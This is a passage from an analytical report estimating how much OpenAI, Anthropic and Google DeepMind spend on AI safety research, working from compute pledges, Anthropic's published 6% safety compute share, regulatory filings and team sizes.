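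This is good evidence that the team didn't get the compute its members expected. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, since a schedule that put most of the compute in the fourth year would have left little for the team by May 2024. Kahn doesn't say how much compute the team received, so readers can't calculate from the article what percentage OpenAI delivered.

If OpenAI had delivered all the computing it pledged, compute would have been by far the team's largest cost. The team had about 25 people left when it closed, so 20,600 chips would have come to about 820 each, costing $14 million per person a year. That is 24 times the $600,000 full cost per employee that McAleese assumed for OpenAI. If the pledge is read as 5% a year, it is still six times as much.

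### Changes to the teams and to the promise

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left, and moved the remaining staff to other research groups. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee less than ten days later to review its safety processes and advise the board. The committee was an oversight body and didn't replace the research team.

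OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, followed the Superalignment team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes it as a group that promoted OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. It had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and made Achiam "chief futurist". Despite the similar name, it had a different job from Superalignment, and there is no sign that it inherited the promised compute. OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 made that compute even harder to trace.

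The promise also changed. In a letter to Altman that July (U.S. Senate, 2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% and, if not, what percentage it was giving to AI safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would uphold the commitment over multiple years, according to NDTV's *CEO Sam Altman also took to twitter to reassure the company's commitment*. His reply answered the first question but gave no measured percentage.

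Altman then posted that OpenAI had committed "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV quoted it. Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023. The 2023 announcement did expect many teams to contribute, but it was about superintelligence alignment and treated the safety of existing products as separate, whereas "safety efforts" could include both. Altman's sentence also has no cut-off date, so taken literally it would have required about 349,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 17 times the 20,600 in the original pledge.

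### The 2026 monitoring overhead

The later 20% comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. OpenAI estimated the overhead of its new safety monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and added that this overhead varies substantially between workloads.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. It takes place when customers use a product, but also when researchers test a model and during reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones. The percentage applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. To get a share of all compute, one has to multiply:

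**monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2 × monitored inference as a share of all compute**

If monitored inference makes up 10% of OpenAI's compute, and monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, then monitoring takes 2% of the total. Even if OpenAI monitored everything else it ran, monitoring would take a sixth of the total, or about 17%, because every 100 units of work would need 20 more for monitoring.

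OpenAI didn't disclose how much of its compute it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the company will not bill customers for this overhead, so OpenAI bears the cost.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If monitored inference accounts for 2% of that spending, monitoring would cost $200 million a year, and at 10% it would cost $1 billion. The higher figure is nearly twice the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s total for 2025, although the expanded monitoring was in place for only part of 2026.

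The computing used to monitor training may not belong in a safety research budget. Designing and testing a monitor is research, because the people who do it learn something they can publish or reuse. Running the finished monitor on every training job is more like ventilating a chemistry laboratory. The work would be dangerous without it, but the expense depends on how much chemistry the laboratory does. If OpenAI doubled its reinforcement learning, its monitoring costs would roughly double with no additional safety research. If its engineers found a way to monitor equally well with half the compute, its safety spending would appear to fall.

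A broader total can reasonably include the overhead, because the money pays for protection against severe risks and OpenAI could otherwise use the chips to train models faster. A broad estimate of in-house safety spending can list the overhead on a separate line, while a comparison with research grants should leave it out. The cost of delays should be treated the same way. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which may have been expensive but did not in itself fund any research.

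### What OpenAI has published about its spending

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published full accounts or the share of its compute used for safety. The best figures for its total spending come from the press. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, and had revenue of $13 billion.

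OpenAI may publish its accounts if it goes public. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It had "not decided on timing yet", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief told the Associated Press that once a company is public "people are checking your balance sheet". A public filing would improve the estimate of the total, but company accounts normally have no line for safety, so the safety share would remain unknown unless OpenAI chose to disclose it.

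### From a percentage to dollars

A dollar estimate for OpenAI's safety compute needs a total, the part of that total used for R&D, and a safety share. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- OpenAI's compute cost $16.3 billion in 2025, the reported cloud bill. OpenAI rents its chips, so this is its own cost, not the revenue it gave up.
- Half of the 2025 compute went to R&D and half to serving customers, as Epoch AI estimates from reported figures.
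- Compute costs $50 billion in 2026, with the same split. The split for 2026 is a guess.
- The safety share is 1%, 5% or 20%. These are illustrations, as OpenAI has published no measured share.

The cloud bill fits Epoch's chip estimates. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew at a steady percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, it averaged about 900,000, or 7.9 billion chip-hours over the year. Dividing the $16.3 billion bill by those hours gives $2.07 an hour, a believable price for a large customer.

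| Safety share | Of R&D compute, 2025 ($8.15bn) | Of all compute, 2025 ($16.3bn) | Of R&D compute, 2026 ($25bn) | Of all compute, 2026 ($50bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $82m | $163m | $250m | $500m |
| 5% | $408m | $815m | $1.25bn | $2.5bn |
| 20% | $1.63bn | $3.26bn | $5bn | $10bn |

The 2023 pledge, read literally, would have cost about $90 million in 2025 at 5% a year and $360 million at 20% a year. Under Altman's 2024 wording, it would have cost $3.26 billion. All three figures are based on the same "20%", but the highest is 36 times the lowest.

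Errors in the other assumptions matter much less than an error in the safety share, which could easily be wrong by a factor of five. If R&D took 40% or 60% of OpenAI's compute in 2025 instead of half, the R&D figures would change by a fifth. Anthropic has disclosed its own safety share, but a rival's percentage can't substitute for OpenAI's.

Kahn's reporting makes the 20% row unlikely for research on severe risks, at least in the pledge's first year. Until OpenAI publishes a better figure, a reasonable placeholder is 1% to 5% of R&D compute, or about $80 million to $410 million in 2025. This range applies a guessed share to a fairly good estimate of total R&D compute. The low end is about nine times the $9 million that McAleese's formula gives for 15 safety staff at OpenAI, but less than the $120 million it gives for 200.

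## Anthropic's published computing share and its stock market filing

Anthropic has measured and published the share of its compute that goes to safety research, which OpenAI has not yet done. On 17 September 2026, it reported that safety research took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July. On 26 October, it publicly filed its S-1 registration statement. Multiplying the 6% by Anthropic's spending on research and development compute would give a dollar estimate, and the company's finances roughly indicate that spending.

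### What the 6% covers

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the figure, along with measurements of how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. The total is the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D that week, so it excludes compute used to answer customers' questions.

Anthropic calls its count of safety work conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The count excluded work that improves both the safety and the capabilities of Anthropic's models, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, such as models that screen conversations for dangerous content.

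The first exclusion could be large. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model both safer and more useful to customers. Under a rule like Anthropic's, an experiment on that method would count toward total R&D compute but not toward the safety portion. A company that did a lot of this research would report a low safety share even if many of its staff thought of themselves as safety researchers.

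Anthropic seems to have used software to sort its computing jobs into categories. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean users of the machine-learning software PyTorch, lists what an outsider would need to check the figure. Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions alongside the numbers, and someone would have to rerun the sorting program on a random subsample of jobs. The definitions matter because many jobs are hard to place. Testing whether a new model deceives its users is clearly safety work, but training the model to follow instructions more faithfully could count as safety work or as something else.

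Anthropic also reported that safety took about 12% of the compute used for AI-led R&D, where Claude does most of a task and people supervise. If AI-led work is a subset of all AI R&D, it can have used at most half of the R&D compute, because 12% of a larger portion would exceed the 6% overall. If it used a quarter, for example, safety would have taken 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest. Large training runs may explain why safety's share was lower overall, since they use many chips and mostly fall outside safety research.

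### R&D compute, all compute and spending

A share of R&D compute is higher than the same work's share of all compute, since the second total also includes the chips that serve customers and those that sit idle. The size of the difference depends on how a company divides its chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for slowing AI development, give an invented example of such a division. Their company uses 64% of its compute for research on capabilities, 4% for other research such as safety, 19% for customers and 4% for safeguard classifiers, and leaves 7% idle. (The percentages add up to 98%, presumably because of rounding.)

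| What counts as safety | Total | Calculation | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | R&D compute | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Safety research | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers | R&D compute plus classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11% |

The company in this example could truthfully report any of the four percentages. The first is almost the same as Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic divides the rest of its compute the same way.

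Larsen and Dean also show the same company after a deliberate slowdown, with 19% of its compute on capabilities research and 11% on other research. Safety's share of R&D compute rises sixfold, from 6% to 37%, but its share of all compute less than triples. Most of the rise comes from cutting the other research. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate on a slowdown, and a jump in its safety share would then partly reflect a smaller total.

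International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) described Anthropic's disclosure as new data on "safety spending", but Anthropic measured only how it allocates its compute. Calculating a share of spending would also require staff costs. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

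A hypothetical company spends $10 billion a year on R&D compute and $3 billion on R&D staff. Safety accounts for 6% of the compute spending ($600 million) and 10% of the staff spending ($300 million), which together make up 6.9% of the R&D budget. If the company spends another $7 billion on serving customers, sales and administration, safety makes up 4.5% of its total spending. The staff and compute percentages could easily differ by much more than they do here.

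Safety's share of chip-hours equals its share of compute cost only if safety jobs run on the same mix of chips as other research. If safety researchers mostly used older chips at half the hourly price, 6% of the chip-hours would account for only about 3% of the compute cost.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic published the measurements a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company did so partly to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows. Another reason is that Anthropic regards compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", so a future agreement to slow down could rely on it. The company described its methods and encouraged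 its competitors to release comparable numbers.

The argument that computing use can be verified has some force, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and a data centre's scheduling software normally logs which job ran on which chips. Nothing comparable exists for how much attention researchers give to safety. But logs can show that a job used 10,000 chips for a week without showing whether it was safety research, so someone still has to judge which jobs count as safety.

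The most practical objection is that outsiders cannot check the number. Anthropic chose the week, the categories and the program that sorted the jobs. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should publish such disclosures regularly and have third-party auditors verify them, because a company could mislabel its work or run it on chips the auditors never see. Anthropic partly accepts this criticism, calling the metrics prototypes and acknowledging that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks.

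Anthropic's treatment of doubtful cases counts in its favour. It left out research that serves both safety and capabilities, and it led with the 6% rather than the 12%, though the opposite choices would have looked more impressive. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also recommend counting borderline work as capabilities research. The 6% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the week it covers, if the sorting program worked as intended.

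Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the compute share.

A recent review of another question suggests what such access might produce. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's staff examined data on training compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found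 most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason that is both commercial and safety-related.

If the same terms applied to the compute share, an evaluator could confirm the 6% while Anthropic kept the total confidential. Readers would have a reliable percentage but couldn't convert it to chip-hours or dollars. They could still use it to track the share over time, which is closer to Anthropic's stated purpose than working out its safety budget.

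### What the registration statement adds

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a preliminary prospectus. Anthropic warns investors on the cover that the information is incomplete and may change, and it left the share price blank. Anthropic (2026) announced the same day that it had not yet decided how many shares to sell and that the registration had not taken effect.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who covers AI, is the most useful guide to the company's finances. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

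Several of these numbers could be misused to estimate a safety budget. Six per cent of $800 billion is $48 billion, but the commitments are for future compute, and much of it will serve customers. If the contracts ran evenly over ten years and half of the chips were used for R&D, both of which are guesses, 6% of the R&D half would be $2.4 billion a year. The reported loss of about $80 billion doesn't measure spending on researchers or chips either. According to Mowshowitz, it arose because Anthropic's stock rose in value and the company had to revalue notes that convert into shares.

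Anthropic's cash figures show that it has used up only about $10 billion of what investors gave it, so customers have covered most of its costs. Money from investors and money from customers both count as Anthropic's internal funds, but a safety budget that depends on sales could shrink if sales fell. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's 45% growth during the third quarter disappointing by the company's standards.

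Ordinary shareholders will have little say over that budget. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Once the shares are on sale, a company set up by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust will generally be able to elect a majority of the directors. Neither arrangement by itself sets a minimum for safety spending.

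Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic barely mentions existential risk to investors, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. Anthropic states on the filing's cover that its unusual structure is consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company may commit to safety in general terms and still avoid discussing what that might cost. If Mowshowitz is right, the filing's tone may lead readers to underestimate the safety budget.

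Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the filing include cash, compute commitments and voting rights, but no figure for safety spending. A separate safety budget would be big news to a reader interested in safety spending, so its absence from the list suggests that Anthropic did not itemise one.

Some commentators accused Anthropic of deliberately leaving its third-quarter results out of the filing. Mowshowitz found this unlikely because the company filed only 26 days after the quarter ended, too soon to prepare full statements to the required standard. Mowshowitz expected the next amendment to add those results along with the price.

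### What a company has to itemise

American accounting rules would not have required Anthropic to show a safety budget. They require a company to report its total research and development expense for each period, which combines salaries, stock compensation, equipment, outside services and a share of overheads. The cost of an experiment on deception is included in the same line as the cost of one that makes a model better at programming.

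Total R&D expense still gives an upper limit on R&D compute spending, since it normally includes that spending as well as researchers' pay. Companies generally record the compute that serves paying customers separately, as a cost of revenue. An analyst can therefore subtract estimated staff costs from R&D expense to get a rough figure for R&D compute spending, then multiply that by the safety share.

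Public companies must also report each business segment's significant expenses if those figures are regularly given to the person who allocates resources, usually the chief executive. If Anthropic's chief executive regularly received a total for safety costs, the company would therefore have to consider whether it was significant enough to publish. Most companies organise these internal reports by product, region or type of cost, and a research topic spread across several teams would rarely have its own total.

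Starting with annual periods that begin after 15 December 2026, a newer rule will require companies to show how much of each expense line consists of employee compensation, depreciation and a few other categories. For R&D, this will separate much of the staff cost from the rest, which should make R&D compute easier to estimate. It will not separate safety staff from other researchers, and rented cloud computing is not one of the named categories.

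SEC rules require a company to describe its workforce and give its number of employees where that is important to understanding the business. They don't require it to give the size of each team. A company could therefore meet all these requirements without telling outsiders anything new about its safety headcount.

### A dollar estimate for Anthropic

The estimate adds the cost of safety compute to the cost of the people:

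**annual in-house safety spending = annual R&D compute cost × 0.06 + number of safety staff × cost per person**

The three columns below cover 2025, a low case for 2026 and a high case for 2026. All three use Anthropic's own cost for compute.

The 2025 column starts with Anthropic's reported cloud bill of about $6.8 billion, which was 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. If half of that went to R&D, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic's R&D compute cost $3.4 billion. The column also assumes that the share measured in July 2026 applied a year earlier.

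The low case uses the bottom of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 842,000 Nvidia H100s. Running those for a year at $2.07 an hour each, the average that OpenAI's figures imply, would cost $15.3 billion, half of which is about $7.6 billion. Anthropic has probably added chips since, so this estimate is closer to its spending rate at the start of 2026 than to its spending over the whole year.

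The high case starts from the third quarter of 2026. Revenue of $16.8 billion and a margin of 11% imply costs of about $15 billion for the quarter, or $60 billion a year. The high case assumes that half of this, $30 billion a year, goes to R&D compute. That is probably close to the maximum, because the other half has to cover the chips that serve customers, all salaries and everything else. Total costs could be higher, because adjusted margins often leave out stock compensation and sometimes other costs.

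For staff, the 2025 column and the low case use McAleese's count of 40 people and full cost of $600,000 each. The high case treats all 170 people that Mentat's figures leave for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together as Anthropic staff, and doubles the cost per person to $1.2 million to allow for higher pay and stock. Neither case adds the researchers' use of Claude, which is probably already included in R&D compute.

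| | 2025 | 2026, low case | 2026, high case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R&D compute | $3.4bn | $7.6bn | $30bn |
| Safety compute at 6% | $205m | $460m | $1.8bn |
| Safety staff | 40 people, $24m | 40 people, $24m | 170 people, $204m |
| Total | about $230m | about $480m | about $2.0bn |

Staff make up 5% of the total in the low case and 10% in the high case, so McAleese's headcount formula would miss nearly all of the cost. The choice of R&D compute matters most because it accounts for a fourfold difference between the two cases for 2026.

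The compute looks large relative to the number of safety researchers. In both 2026 cases, it comes to roughly $11 million per researcher, enough to run about 600 H100s all year at $2.07 an hour. At a full 20% a year, OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have provided a similar amount for each Superalignment researcher. Some of Anthropic's safety compute may well go to people outside the teams that McAleese counted, or to agents that run many experiments for one person. R&D compute may also cost less than these cases assume.

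Even so, Anthropic's in-house safety spending was probably comparable with that of the largest philanthropic programme. The estimate for 2025 is about two thirds of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed that year. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Anthropic's low case for that year is a little under half of that $1 billion, and its high case is about twice that amount.

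### If the week was unusual or the definition wider

One week is about 2% of a year, and AI companies' chip use varies from week to week. Suppose safety research always uses 60,000 chips, and total R&D uses 1 million chips in one week and 1.5 million in the next, when a large training run begins. The safety share falls from 6% to 4%, even though safety research uses as many chips as before. Over the two weeks together, the share is 120,000 divided by 2.5 million, or 4.8%. An annual figure should likewise add up chip-hours across weeks before dividing, so that busy weeks get more weight.

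Anthropic's R&D compute may also have grown since July. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress is about 1.5 times as fast. If compute doubles too, its speed doubles.

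Tadepalli concludes from this that AI assistance accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, whereas METR tentatively estimated about 80%. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training is only part of R&D compute. It remains unclear how much R&D compute Anthropic bought, but growth in total R&D compute could lower the safety share without any cut to safety research. If the total doubled and safety compute stayed the same, the share would drop from 6% to 3%.

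Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's measured R&D work in February and 26% in August. If safety researchers and their colleagues adopted agents at different speeds, the July division of compute could already be out of date.

The table below holds annual R&D compute fixed and varies the safety share. The 12% row assumes that research serving both safety and capabilities uses as much compute as pure safety research. This figure is unrelated to the 12% that Anthropic reported for AI-led work.

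| Average safety share of R&D compute | Low case ($7.6bn) | High case ($30bn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3%, if the measured week was unusually high | $230m | $0.9bn |
| 6%, as measured | $460m | $1.8bn |
| 12%, if the definition includes dual-purpose research | $910m | $3.6bn |

Rounding alone makes the high case uncertain by up to $150 million in either direction, because "about 6%" could mean anything from 5.5% to 6.5%. That $150 million is about six times the $24 million staff cost in the low case.

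Safety classifiers must be added separately because the 6% excludes them, and those that screen customers' conversations are probably outside R&D compute too. In Larsen and Dean's invented company, classifiers use as much compute as safety research. If the same were true at Anthropic, a broad total that included both classifiers and dual-purpose research would be three times the narrow one, or about $1.4 billion to $5.4 billion for compute. Both additions are guesses, and Anthropic could replace them with measurements by publishing two more percentages for the same week.

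The company's annual accounts for 2026 should narrow the range for the other factor, R&D compute spending. If they showed R&D expense of $20 billion, for example, R&D compute could hardly have averaged the $30 billion in the high case. Even if all $20 billion went to compute, 6% of it would be $1.2 billion.

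## Google DeepMind's safety spending inside Alphabet's accounts

Google DeepMind has not published a compute pledge like OpenAI's or a measured safety share like Anthropic's. Because it is a division of Alphabet, investors see its costs only as part of Alphabet's. An analyst can try to narrow down Alphabet's total, or estimate what each member of the safety team costs and add up the results. The second method works better because Alphabet's published figures are not nearly detailed enough to isolate safety research, but it covers only staff costs.

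### AI research in Alphabet's annual report

Alphabet spent $61.1 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $49.3 billion in 2024, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). That total covers Search, Android, phones and self-driving cars as well as AI models. It also includes most of a $2.1 billion charge for employees' stock at Waymo, the self-driving car company.

Alphabet also reports a narrower figure, the loss from its "Alphabet-level activities". These are costs it doesn't assign to any of the three business groups whose profits it reports (Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets). The loss was $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024 and $9.2 billion in 2023. Alphabet attributes it mainly to shared AI research and development, including pay and computing for its general AI models.

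The $16.8 billion is the closest figure in the annual report to a budget for Google DeepMind, but it also includes corporate philanthropy, severance, some finance and legal costs, and some fines. Alphabet doesn't give the amount for each, so part of the $6.2 billion increase in 2025 may have had nothing to do with AI. The figure normally excludes engineering that Search or Cloud does for its own products, which counts as a cost of that business.

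Alphabet separates employee compensation from other costs for Google Services and Google Cloud, but not for Alphabet-level activities, so readers can't tell how much of the $16.8 billion went to researchers and how much to chips. A definition of safety broad enough to include content review would spread safety spending across more lines of the accounts, because Alphabet records content reviewers' pay under cost of revenues, not R&D.

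### The British company's accounts

DeepMind started in London, and its original company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still files accounts in the United Kingdom. The figures below come from its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. The third row is total administration expenses minus staff costs.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from other Alphabet companies | £1,527m | £1,325m |
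| Staff and related costs | £826m | £1,012m |
| Other administration expenses | £564m | £102m |
| Profit after tax | £113m | £174m |

Google DeepMind earns its income by selling research to the rest of Alphabet at a profit. Adding its spending to Alphabet's R&D total would count the same research twice.

DeepMind's accounts don't give enough information to calculate an average cost per employee. British company law requires firms to state their average number of employees, so readers can usually divide staff costs by that number. But other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's entire workforce and pass on the cost, and the note that lists the £1,012 million includes no headcount.

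Staff and related costs, roughly $1.3 billion at the 2024 exchange rate of about $1.28 to the pound, can also be used to estimate headcount. McAleese's 2023 estimate assumed a full cost of $400,000 per DeepMind employee, and at that rate the money would pay for about 3,200 people. At $600,000 each, it would pay for about 2,200.

Older figures point to the higher cost. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* put staff and related costs at £468 million in 2019 and the workforce at around 1,000 people worldwide, which works out to about £468,000 (roughly $600,000) per person. This average is rough because the headcount dates from after the end of the financial year and "related costs" may include more than pay.

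Google UK's headcount is not a good substitute for DeepMind's. Google UK had 7,029 staff in 2024, according to City AM's *Google UK cuts 400 jobs as turnover nears £3bn*, and dividing DeepMind's staff costs by that number would give £144,000 per person. But nothing suggests that the two groups are the same, and DeepMind says only that its workers are employed by other companies in the Alphabet group.

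The 82% fall in other expenses is also easy to misread. DeepMind attributes the drop in its total expenses to smaller charges from the rest of the group, which could mean that its researchers used less of what the group provides or that Alphabet billed another subsidiary for it. In DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which cover 2023, Ernst & Young describe checking the group's internal pricing policy and testing how it calculated the charges. That is good evidence that Alphabet followed its policy, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because a policy designed for billing and tax needn't reflect what the research cost.

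### The size of the safety team

The safety researchers have disclosed more. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes their team as the company's main one working on technical approaches to existential risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) One part of the team studies alignment, including interpretability and ways to supervise AI systems whose work people struggle to check. The other part, Frontier Safety, tests models for dangerous capabilities.

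*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an October 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, says the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked for the team's size, the reply was that anything "between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on where one draws the boundaries.

Together, the two growth rates mean the team nearly doubled in less than two years. Working backwards from the team's own range of 30 to 50 people gives about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023 and 22 to 36 at the end. McAleese's guess of 5 to 20 for that year was therefore probably too low. The September 2025 count of 30 equals the bottom of the range the team had given almost a year earlier, so it was probably too low as well, unless the team had stopped growing.

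Little newer first-hand information is available. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, which was online by April 2025, the team called itself small relative to Google but gave no number.

The range of 30 to 50 excludes people who work on the safety of current products. According to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, a brief summary of press coverage, Google placed its AGI safety researchers in a larger organisation that also works on problems like harmful medical advice and bias. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page covers further work on security, privacy and the factual accuracy of language models. Elsewhere at Google, staff remove bad advertisements and protect accounts. Few analysts would count all of these people as AI safety staff, but some of the work on security and misuse would fit even a fairly strict definition.

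### A staff-only estimate

The table multiplies three team sizes by three costs per person. The team sizes are the bottom of the 2024 range, the top of that range, and 95 people, the size a team of 50 would reach after growing 38% a year for two more years. The costs are McAleese's $400,000, the $600,000 average from the older DeepMind figures, and $1 million to allow for higher pay since then.

| Team size | $400,000 each | $600,000 each | $1 million each |
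| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 people | $12m | $18m | $30m |
| 50 people | $20m | $30m | $50m |
| 95 people | $38m | $57m | $95m |

For 2024, $12 million to $30 million is a reasonable range, because the first two rows match the team's own account and the first two columns use costs with some basis in evidence. For 2026, the range is roughly $20 million to $95 million, but the upper part depends on growth that nobody outside Google has confirmed. These figures use the narrow definition of safety. A team of 50 people working on current products would add $20 million to $50 million.

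Even the highest figure is only 0.6% of the 2025 loss from Alphabet-level activities and less than 0.2% of Alphabet's R&D spending. The Waymo stock charge alone was 22 times that figure, so no change in the safety team's size could show up in Alphabet's published totals.

### Why a compute figure would be a guess

Safety researchers at Google DeepMind use a lot of computing. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, the team lists "substantial amounts of compute" among the reasons its work would be hard to do outside a leading AI company. That phrase doesn't specify how much computing the team uses or what it costs.

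DeepMind's British accounts don't help, because the chips it uses must be on the books of other Alphabet companies. The accounts list computer equipment that originally cost £709,000 and now has no book value. They also report that the company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, including heating, an average of about 845 kilowatts. That would run roughly 580 Nvidia H100 chips if the offices used no energy at all. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind is the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s.

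Alphabet manages its data centres centrally. AI researchers, cloud customers and products such as Search and YouTube share their chips, which include graphics chips from outside suppliers and Google's own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Alphabet charges its businesses for this infrastructure "generally based on usage, headcount, or revenue". A charge based on usage would roughly follow the number of chip-hours, but a charge based on headcount would be the same for two teams of equal size, even if one trained large models and the other wrote policy documents. Someone with access to the internal bills would therefore need to know which method produced them in order to interpret them.

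Choosing a price for the chips is also harder than it is for OpenAI, which rents its chips and gets an invoice. Google doesn't buy finished TPUs at a market price, so its cost depends on how it spreads design, manufacturing and data centre expenses over the chips. The cost also depends on whether an analyst counts equipment when it is bought or as it depreciates. In 2025, Alphabet's capital expenditure, mostly on technical infrastructure, was $91.4 billion, while depreciation was $21.1 billion. Counting purchases would give a cost more than four times as high, partly because some of the new equipment wasn't yet running.

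The third possible price, revenue forgone, is harder to estimate for Google because it has cloud customers. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). With demand growing that fast, Google could probably have rented out many of the chips that its researchers used. OpenAI and Anthropic would otherwise use their chips mainly to serve their own models. Google could do that too, or rent the bare chips to other companies, possibly including its rivals, and each use would bring in a different amount of revenue.

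A rough calculation puts spending on safety compute between $42 million and $756 million, an 18-fold range. It assumes that compute made up a quarter to three quarters of the $16.8 billion, or $4.2 billion to $12.6 billion. It also assumes that safety's share of compute was between 1%, the low end of the placeholder range for OpenAI, and the 6% that Anthropic measured. Neither percentage is evidence about Google. Adding the midpoint to the staff estimate would make almost all of the total a guess.

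### What companies must disclose

None of the main disclosure rules makes any of the three companies report what it spends on safety.

Alphabet is subject to the same American accounting and workforce rules that apply to Anthropic's planned share sale, and its annual report shows how little those rules reveal about a research topic. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, allocates resources using each business's operating profit. Safety research isn't a business with its own profit, so the report has no separate line for it.

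Securities law also requires companies to disclose certain information that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Alphabet took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua. At that rate, it takes in $95 million, the highest staff estimate, in under two hours. A budget of that size is very unlikely to be material on its own. Safety spending could matter more at Anthropic, where it may account for a few per cent of all costs. A serious AI accident could be material to any of these companies, but they can warn investors about that risk without publishing what they spend to prevent it.

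California's SB 53, a 2025 safety law for the most powerful AI models, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and each new model they release must come with a published report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using models internally.

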